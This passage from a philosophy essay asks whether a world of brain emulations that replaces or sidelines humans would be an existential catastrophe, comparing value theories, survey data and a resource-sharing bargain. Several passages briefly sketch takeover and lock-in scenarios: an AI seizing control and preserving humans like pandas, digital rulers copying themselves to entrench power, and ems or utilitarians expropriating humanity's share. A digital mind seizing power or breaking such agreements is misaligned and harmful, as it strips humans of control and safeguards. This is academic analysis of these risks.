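Naming each outcome separately helps avoid confusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes civilisational collapse, permanent human disempowerment and human extinction, and reserves the term "AI extinction risk" for the extinction of biological humans. In those terms, the em world in which humans die out is a case of human extinction, however happy the ems are. The version in which humans live as rich retirees might involve permanent disempowerment, depending on how much control their wealth gives them.

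### Where the em world falls in Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, using the broad meaning of "humanity". The classes depend on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have.

| Class | What happens | An em world that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Humans die, and the ems soon die out too |
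| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Ems stay near subsistence and technology stops advancing |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right | Ems have bad lives for ever, or no experiences |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them | A good em society turns into Bostrom's world of mindless outsourcers |

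A total utilitarian would not classify either version of the fixed case as human extinction, because a trillion minds survive in both. If em welfare stayed at 1 forever although much better lives were possible, the em world would be a flawed realisation. If welfare later rose to 10, the em world might not belong in any of the four classes.

Bostrom's classes suit a person-affecting view less well. Someone who counts only existing people could class the deaths of all humans as flawed realisation by reading "desirable" as "desirable for people alive now". But Bostrom noted in 2002 that, on that reading, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years later would be a disaster, because nearly everyone alive in 2002 would have died by then unless medicine or cryonics saved them. He left the underlying question about value unresolved.

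A humanist who holds the survival view would define "humanity" narrowly and classify an em world without humans as human extinction. One who holds the goods view would ask how ems spend their time. The em world is a flawed realisation if ems only ever work, and a case of subsequent ruination if they have friendships and music at first but later lose them. Keeping some humans alive doesn't guarantee success on the goods view. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a future with almost no value in which an AI takes over and preserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have preserved giant pandas. A humanist might see human retirees in an em world as similar to those pandas if they had food and safety but nothing worthwhile to do.

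### How the comparison changes the verdict

Greaves favours a definition that makes the comparison explicit. She suggests that an existential catastrophe is an event that loses a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. (Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) She measures that value against what would remain if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Roughly, an event is a catastrophe if

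(E − V) ÷ (E − X) > α

where E is the value people could expect before the event, V is the value they can expect after it, X is the value after immediate, painless extinction, and α is a large fraction. Greaves says that α could be 90 percent, but that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

In the fixed case, X is 0, because immediate extinction leaves neither humans nor ems. Now suppose that humanity could have had a trillion ems at welfare 10 instead of 1, with the same rich retirees. That future has a total of 10,096 billion units, while the em world with retirees has 1,096 billion. A total utilitarian who expected the better future would therefore see a loss of 89.1 percent, which is a catastrophe if α is 50 percent but not if α is 90 percent. If the humans die, the loss is 90.1 percent, which is a catastrophe at either threshold.

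The next table also includes a future without ems in which medicine gives existing people another 1,400 years at today's quality of life. They get 350 units each, or 2,800 billion in total. Each entry in the last four columns is the value of the em world divided by the value of the future it is compared with.

| Compared with | Total utilitarian, humans retired | Total utilitarian, humans dead | Existing people only, humans retired | Existing people only, humans dead |
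|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 13.7 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| A trillion ems at welfare 10, humans retired | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| No ems, and 1,400 more years for everyone | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0 |

For someone who counts only existing people, missing the future with happier ems is no loss, because the retirees have 96 billion units in both cases. But if existing people miss the future with longer lives, they lose 97 percent of what they could have had, even if they retire rich. The asymmetry changes none of these figures as long as every em's welfare is above zero. If ems' welfare were −0.1, the world with retirees would be worse than immediate extinction, and so a catastrophe by any of these comparisons. A wide person-affecting view, unlike one that counts only existing people, would count missing the happier ems as a loss.

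Humanists would need other information. Someone with the survival view sees no difference between ems at 1 and ems at 10 if the human line continues in both futures. Humanity's chance of surviving without ems matters more. If a war were likely to kill everyone and ems could prevent it, even a risky em economy might improve that chance. Someone with the goods view would want to know why the happier ems are happier. Getting the less happy em world instead would be a much greater loss if the happier ems had time for love and art than if they merely enjoyed checking invoices more.

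### Why the better future has to be likely

Pointing out that a better future was possible doesn't show that anyone should have expected it. Suppose that, before the em world arrives as a surprise, humanity has a probability p of reaching the future with a trillion ems at 10, and will otherwise stay as it is today. A total utilitarian should then expect

10,096p + 80(1 − p) billion units

The em world with retirees is better than that if p is below about 10 percent. If p is between 10 and 21 percent, it is worse, but the loss is less than half of what people could expect. Above 21 percent, the em world is a catastrophe by the 50 percent threshold.

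If p is below about 5 percent, the em world at least doubles what people could expect. In *Existential risk and existential hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) propose defining existential risk by expected value. This leads them to the parallel idea of existential hope, the chance of an extremely good event, which they call an "existential eucatastrophe". A total utilitarian could therefore call the same em world a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe, depending on a forecast of what would have happened without it.

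If events are judged against expectations, a disaster that was nearly inevitable hardly counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the em world has a 95 percent chance of arriving and the future with happier ems has a 5 percent chance. The expected total is then 1,546 billion, and the arrival of the em world loses only 29 percent of that. Greaves discusses a similar problem with catastrophes that people already know about, and suggests judging them by the evidence available before they happened or became settled. For ems, that might mean going back to a time when humanity could still have taken another path.

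### What happens after the em era

Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be permanent. He wrote in 2002 that even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would not be an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. Hanson's em era would last only a year or two, so it would meet the definition only if it caused a permanent loss.

For a total utilitarian, the em era's length matters less than whether it leads to the vast civilisation that Bostrom thinks could spread across the galaxies. If all other outcomes are worth almost nothing by comparison, the em era loses more than half of the expected value when it makes such a future less than half as likely as it would have been otherwise. Lowering the chance from 50 to 20 percent would be a catastrophe even if every em enjoyed life, and the opposite change would be a great success even if most ems were miserable.

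Many people will find that last result hard to accept, especially in a case Greaves describes. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all and then dies, and the world returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could be as great as the loss from human extinction, but it wouldn't be permanent. Greaves says we might want to exclude the case to focus on realistic dangers, which usually involve permanent losses. Ems make short-lived horrors more realistic, because people could create ems quickly and run them fast. A definition that requires permanence would then exclude some of the worst things that could happen in an em era.

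A small chance of escape shouldn't be enough to make a loss count as temporary. Suppose the ems' welfare will stay at 1 forever unless a reform with a 1 percent chance of success raises it to 10. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, humanity has lost none of it, because the reform could still succeed. But the expected total is only 1,186 billion, less than an eighth of the 10,096 billion that would result if the reform succeeded. Greaves uses a similar case, a world dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, to argue that potential should take probabilities into account.

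A short era could also settle what happens for a very long time. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who gains power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and then uses advanced AI to stay in power indefinitely. Digital rulers would have extra advantages, because they could store copies of themselves in many places and check them against the originals to prevent any change in their goals. Decisions about the legal rights of digital minds, or about who owns other star systems, could also become permanent. If the first em governments made such decisions, the effects would remain even if their era ended after two years. People might not notice at the time, but Greaves argues that when a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent, the catastrophe occurs then, not when its subjects find out.

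People who care mainly about existing humans have even less reason to take comfort in the shortness of the em era. If 8 billion people die in its first year, nothing later will bring them back. The extinction of *Homo sapiens* would also be permanent unless someone later recreated the species.

### Replacing two categories with a scale

Bostrom has proposed that people who want to do the most good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule Maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that Maxipok would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or almost worthless, but that they probably aren't. Bostrom accepted that the idea of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously from good to bad.

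*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the problem with the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of human extinction this century from 1 percent to 0, but would also make the future 5 percent less valuable through permanent authoritarian control. If humanity's survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because a loss of 5 percent isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

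One could defend sorting futures into two groups by arguing that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually become nearly ideal. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might never care about what is good, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Competition among ems could push them all towards the same life of endless work.

Another defence is that value has a ceiling, so most decent futures come close to the best one. This will appeal to humanists who want human goods to continue but don't need ever more of them. A hundred billion free and very happy people might seem about as good as a future could get. But suffering doesn't seem to have such a limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad, so futures that include suffering could still vary enormously in value.

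The best use of resources might also be thousands of times better than ordinary uses. If the ems' hardware could support a trillion minds at welfare 10,000, ems at welfare 1 would achieve about 0.01 percent of the best possible total, and ems at 10 about 0.1 percent. Both would look like catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic about whether differences this large exist, but points out that different groups might share the available resources. If one tenth of the ems lived at 10,000 and the rest at 1, the total would be about 10 percent of the maximum, which is neither close to zero nor close to the maximum. Such sharing fits Hanson's scenario well, since humans and many different ems would own parts of the economy and use them for different purposes.

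Judging futures on a scale avoids giving too much importance to an arbitrary threshold. In the fixed case with retirees, if people expected ems to have a welfare of 10 and α is 50 percent, the em world stops being a catastrophe when the ems' welfare passes about 4.95. Raising their welfare from 1 to 4.9 adds 3,900 billion units but still leaves a catastrophe, while raising it from 4.9 to 5 adds only 100 billion and turns the catastrophe into a success.

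*Beyond Existential Risk* separates the value of an action into two parts, one from changing the chance of an existential catastrophe and one from improving the future if no catastrophe occurs:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Here P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe before and after the action, and K₀ and K₁ are the values of the future if humanity avoids it. Suppose the only possible catastrophe is the extinction of both humans and ems, which has a 10 percent chance of happening, and the future will otherwise be the em world with retirees. Eliminating the risk would gain about 110 billion units. Raising the ems' welfare from 1 to 2 without changing the risk would gain 900 billion. If humanity can do only one, a total utilitarian should therefore choose to improve the ems' lives.

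*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests giving priority to any issue where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. If that expected value is 10,096 billion units, 0.1 percent is about 10 billion units, or 0.01 for each em. A slightly longer rest break for every em might add that much, and the deaths of 840 million retirees would subtract it. A total utilitarian would consider the two changes equally important. Someone who counts only existing people would see no benefit in the rest break, but would consider the deaths a loss of more than a tenth of the total value they count.

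## Choosing when the three verdicts conflict

When the three views still disagree about the em world after the facts are settled, polls might show which values most people share. People who remain unsure can weigh the views by how likely each is to be right, or look for an arrangement that satisfies most of what each side wants.

### What people say when researchers ask

Hanson's evidence that people judge the far future by how warm and honest its inhabitants are comes from eight studies with 595 participants, reported in *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013). Participants imagined society in 2050 after some change, such as success against climate change, legal marijuana or more power for a religious group. They rated how that society would differ from today's in matters such as crime, inequality, technology and people's character. Only expected benevolence, meaning people's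 warmth and morality, predicted participants' present attitudes to the change consistently across the topics.

The finding doesn't establish Hanson's conclusion in *Choices* that people care little about most other things. If everyone expects legal marijuana to leave poverty unchanged, poverty can't explain who supports legalisation, even if people care a lot about poverty. The studies were also about ordinary human societies, so they don't show what people would give up to keep humans in existence.

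Research on extinction comes closer to that question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that about 78 percent of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. They then adapted Parfit's comparison for 1,251 British participants, who ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The table gives the share who chose the last two.

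| Version of the question | Extinction makes the greater difference |
|---|---|
| People die | 23% |
| Zebras die | 44% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long future that survivors could have | 50% |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants have a very long and far better future | 77% |

In an American sample, the share rose from 19 percent in the first version to 67 percent in the last. The 23 percent figure suggests that most people start by thinking about the victims, much as someone with a person-affecting view would. In the fixed case, existing people lose 64 billion units if 80 percent of humanity is killed, and only another 16 billion if the rest are killed too. Participants who read the last version may have been responding to a humanist reason rather than a total-utilitarian one, because its text also mentioned that extinction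 would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

Schubert and colleagues also asked the first American group whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, which leans only slightly toward the total utilitarian view.

How much people say they care about extinction also depends on the question asked. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63 percent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing the risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Participants' main reasons for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the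 pain of those who die. These reasons don't fit neatly into any one of the three value systems.

Attitudes to uploading also vary with religious belief. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, found the least moral approval of uploading among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own existence mattered. Earlier research found more approval among people who feared death.

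The recent poll closest to the question of replacement asked about AI in general, not copies of human brains. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as successes. Of the respondents, 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI, 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Only 20 percent found a world without work appealing, and 65 percent opposed it. That result casts doubt on the fixed case's assumption that the retirees would be better off than people are today.

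In 2023, 69 percent of Americans already supported a ban on sentient AI and 38 percent supported legal rights for it, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). But someone could support the ban to prevent the AI from suffering.

### What majority opinion can show

Many people who reject a future full of digital minds may do so because they think those minds would not be conscious. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola says that only about 23 percent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. The 67 experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave it a median probability of 90 percent. To measure people's values separately from their beliefs about consciousness, pollsters would have to ask them to suppose that the ems were conscious and happy.

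Wide agreement can be evidence for a moral view if people reach it independently and after some thought. But if support for an answer changes from 23 to 77 percent after a paragraph about the future, the answer isn't a settled conviction. These polls also leave out ems, who are one side of the dispute. In the fixed case, ems outnumber humans by 125 to 1 and would win any vote. Employers could decide how ems voted by choosing whom to copy, and it would be strange if running more copies of someone made that person's moral views correct.

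Polls are better evidence of what existing people want than of which view is right. Someone who thinks welfare consists of getting what one wants should take those wants into account. Polls also show whether a government that welcomed ems would have its citizens' consent. Neither point helps someone torn between the three views decide which one to believe.

### Weighing the views by expected value

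A person who is unsure which view is correct can assign each one a credence, or degree of confidence. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord examine the proposal that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and choose the outcome with the highest expected value, using our credence in each view as its probability.

Suppose someone has credence c in total utilitarianism and 1 − c in the view that only existing people count. They should prefer the em world without humans to today's world if

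c × (1,000 − 80) > (1 − c) × 80

which means c must be above 8 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure that only existing people count should therefore choose the world in which all those people are dead. With 100 trillion ems at welfare 1, the threshold falls to 0.08 percent. With Bostrom's 10³⁸ digital minds, it falls to about one in 10²⁷.

Greaves and Ord show that this happens in a wide range of cases. As the number of possible people grows, the stakes grow without limit for a total utilitarian, but not on average views or on views that count only existing people. In one of their examples, people today can give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 7 billion new people each century, 70 trillion lives are at stake. To a total utilitarian, reducing the risk is worth 700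 million lives, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million. The sacrifice is then justified if one's credence in total utilitarianism is about 1 percent as large as one's credence in the person-affecting view. If humanity could settle 100,000 planets, as in another of their examples, a credence one hundred-millionth as large is enough.

A larger em population doesn't always make the em world the better choice, however. Greaves and Ord show that dividing credence among several critical-level views works like holding a single view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. Suppose someone divides their credence between total utilitarianism, which has a critical level of 0, and a view with a critical level of 2. If they give the second view more than 46 percent, the average passes 0.92, and the em world without humans becomes worse than today's. If they give it more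 than half, the average exceeds the ems' welfare of 1, and every extra em makes the future worse. Greaves and Ord expect future people's welfare to exceed any plausible average critical level, but warn that "mediocre additional lives" could reverse their conclusions. Hanson's subsistence workers might well have such lives.

The asymmetry also still matters when there are many ems. In the earlier example with a miserable 1 percent, each trillion ems adds 1,000 billion units for a total utilitarian and subtracts 20 billion for someone who accepts the asymmetry. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of ems, so favouring the em world always requires a credence of at least about 2 percent in total utilitarianism.

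Humanists are harder to include because they have no agreed unit of value. If humanity's survival is given a finite value, enough happy ems would outweigh it. If it is given an infinite value, even a tiny credence in the survival view would outweigh any finite number of ems. Neither seems a sensible way to account for humanists' concerns.

### How to compare the stakes

The 8 percent threshold also depends on assuming that a unit of welfare for an existing person matters equally on both views. This is a natural way to compare them, since both count benefits to existing people in the same way and disagree only about who else counts. But someone who wants to give both views equal influence could rescale them so that the gap between the best and worst available outcomes is the same on each.

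After rescaling, if the options are today's world and the two versions of the em world, a person needs a credence of about 48 percent in total utilitarianism, up from 8 percent, to prefer the version without humans to today's world. Adding more ems can't bring the required credence below 45 percent.

But the result now depends on which other options are available. Suppose humanity could also create a trillion ems at welfare −10 alongside the rich retirees. That option would lower the worst possible total to −9,904 billion, so the difference between today's world and the em world without humans would look small to a total utilitarian by comparison. The required credence would rise from 48 to 91 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new about either world. Greaves and Ord point out that rescaling over all possible outcomes would avoid this, but that it's hard to say what all the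 possible outcomes are.

Even if the views can be compared fairly, one might doubt that expected value should decide between them. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to repay you. If you always maximise expected value, you will hand it over as long as the promised reward is large enough. Greaves and Ord think their own cases are more like insuring a house, which is sensible even though a fire is unlikely. They suggest that an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence in total and critical-level views, and note that their cases require people to override only mild preferences.

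The em world without humans is different, because almost everyone strongly objects to the death of everybody they know. A person could reasonably use expected value to justify small sacrifices for future generations and refuse to use it here, but would need to explain where the method stops working. Greaves and Ord concede that it's not unreasonable to reject the method altogether because of results like these.

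### Favourite theories and moral parliaments

A simpler rule is to act on whichever view you find most likely. Suppose you give 40 percent credence to total utilitarianism, 35 percent to the person-affecting view that only existing people count, and 25 percent to the humanist's survival view. You would then accept an em world without humans, despite being 60 percent sure that it would be terrible. The rule also depends on how you sort the views. If you divide total utilitarianism into versions based on pleasure and on preferences, with 20 percent each, the person-affecting view becomes the most likely and you would make the opposite choice.

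Bostrom, who worked on the idea with Ord, has suggested imagining a moral parliament instead. Each view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, so even a majority has a reason to bargain.

With the same credences, total utilitarians have 40 of 100 seats, and dividing them into two parties doesn't change that. In a straight vote between today's world and the em world without humans, they lose by 60 to 40, no matter how many ems there would be. They can do better by offering the other delegates secure incomes for everyone alive and enough land for future human generations, in return for permission to create ems. Nearly every delegate might vote for that deal.

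Nobody has settled how the delegates in a moral parliament should bargain. The humanists can hold out for generous terms if today's world continues whenever talks fail, but they have to accept much less if an em economy is already growing. Total utilitarians might also give up their votes on every other issue to get their way on this one, because they think so much is at stake, so a parliament would reduce the influence of large numbers without removing it.

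### Why a small share could be enough

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom work out what a bargain might look like. They compare three ways to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources.

| Policy | Humans' share | Digital minds' share | Value for a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
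|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Tiny by comparison | The best of the three |
| B | 0% | 100% | The best of the three | None, if humans die out |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of B | 90% or more of A |

Policy C does well because the two sides value additional resources differently. For a total utilitarian, value falls in proportion to the resources that digital minds give up, so giving up 0.01 percent of the resources loses about 0.01 percent of the value. People who want a good life for themselves and their families gain less from each addition to their wealth. If the economy becomes vast, a tiny share can give them nearly everything they could use.

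Suppose people have a welfare of 10 with today's resources, and each tenfold increase in resources adds 0.2. If the economy grows ten-billion-fold, humans who own all of it have a welfare of 12. If they own 0.01 percent of it, they still have a million times today's resources and a welfare of 11.2, or 93 percent as much. Tossing a coin between A and B would give each side only a 50 percent chance of getting its way, so both should prefer C.

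In the fixed case, a total utilitarian could give humans a larger share. If all the resources would support a trillion ems at welfare 1, each 1 percent given to humans reduces em welfare by 10 billion units. The retirees' welfare totals 96 billion units, so keeping them alive raises total welfare as long as they need less than 9.6 percent of the resources. The conflict appears when humans need more than that, or when better-designed minds could get much more welfare from the resources humans use.

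The size of the economy matters to humans too. A share of 0.01 percent is worth as much as everything humanity has today only after the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Even if it doubled every month, as Hanson expects, that would take more than 13 months, and people with nothing else to live on would starve in the meantime. Humans would therefore need a guaranteed income from the start, or a share that began high and fell as the economy grew.

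Policy C also works less well if existing people can keep benefiting from more wealth. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that a digital mind can buy faster hardware and live more subjective years in each calendar year, with gains almost proportional to spending at first. Existing people who survived as uploads could do the same. If 8 billion of them valued each extra year as much as the last, a ten-thousandth of the resources might give them only about a ten-thousandth of what they wanted. The bargain is most attractive to people who would be content with a long, comfortable human life.

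Someone who accepts the asymmetry would add a condition about suffering. Shulman and Bostrom agree that any consensus policy should reduce the potential to mass-produce misery, even if humans have to give something up. Humans don't need miserable digital minds to thrive, and total utilitarians don't want them, so this condition should be one of the easier ones to agree on.

### Humanists who object to being marginal

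Policy C gives humanists who hold the survival view most of what they want, provided that humans use their share to raise later generations. People who hold the goods view can accept it too if humans, ems or both keep time for friendship and art. But some humanists want human beings to remain at the centre of events, and wealth can't make up for losing that place. The 68 percent of Americans who want humans to make all major decisions can't get nine tenths of what they want if humans hold only a ten-thousandth of the power.

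If everyone in the fixed case had one vote, humans would have 0.8 percent of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. If all trillion ems descended from a thousand people, they would have a thousand votes in total, and humans would stay firmly in control. Humans might well accept this rule for people who could clone themselves at will, to stop anyone from winning elections by creating extra voters. The rule is much harder to defend once the copies have spent decades leading separate lives, because each would have only a billionth of a vote.

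Humans and ems could also divide authority by place, with humans governing all or part of the Earth and ems governing themselves elsewhere. That would satisfy people who want control over their own communities, but not people who want humanity to direct the future as a whole. The second group would have to severely limit the number of ems or ban them, and a total utilitarian would lose nearly everything under a permanent ban.

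*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* reports another reason to refuse, from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. If humanity creates beings with stronger claims to scarce resources, it might be obliged to hand those resources over. Humans can avoid this obligation by never creating such beings. Policy C answers this objection only if humans could rightly keep their share once ems who needed it more existed.

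### Keeping the bargain

That makes the bargain hard to sustain morally as well as practically, since even a person-affecting view counts ems once they exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian would then give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

Familiar ideas of fairness could have a similar effect. If humans and ems received equal basic incomes, each new copy would claim another share, until the payment was too small to keep a human alive. Paying according to need would be no better for humans, since the money that kept one person alive for a day might support an em for a year. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting reproduction, perhaps by requiring anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough money for its needs. They think we would accept the same rule for humans if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

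Their test is especially demanding for ems. Shulman and Bostrom argue that very different minds might reasonably receive different treatment, but they acknowledge that this doesn't apply to brain emulations, because they are so similar to human minds. Their best defence of the humans' share compares it to the support societies give elderly and disabled people, whose care can be expensive. This could justify keeping humans alive and comfortable, but it wouldn't obviously justify giving each of them a fortune while ems lived at subsistence.

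To make the arrangement last, Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They recognise that shaping someone's values to secure their consent may be wrong, but reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. That reply is weaker for ems, since the default is the character of the person who was scanned. But governments could follow the proposal without editing any ems, by licensing copies only of people with a record of keeping promises. Employers would still favour the most productive of these people.

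Ems as a group would have little reason to take the humans' share, because doing so would make them only about 0.01 percent richer. A small gang of ems would have far more to gain, because in an economy a million times the size of today's, that share would be worth a hundred times everything humanity now owns. The bargain therefore depends on courts and police that can stop a minority, and on avoiding the steady risk of expropriation that worried Caplan.

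Committed total utilitarians would also be tempted to take the humans' share. On Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ digital lives per century, even 0.01 percent of the resources could support 10³⁴ of them. Total utilitarians have good reason to promise humans a share while they still need human permission to create ems. Once the ems are running, total utilitarians have much less reason to keep the promise, unless breaking it would have serious consequences. Humans would therefore need to secure their legal rights, and some means of enforcing them, before giving permission.
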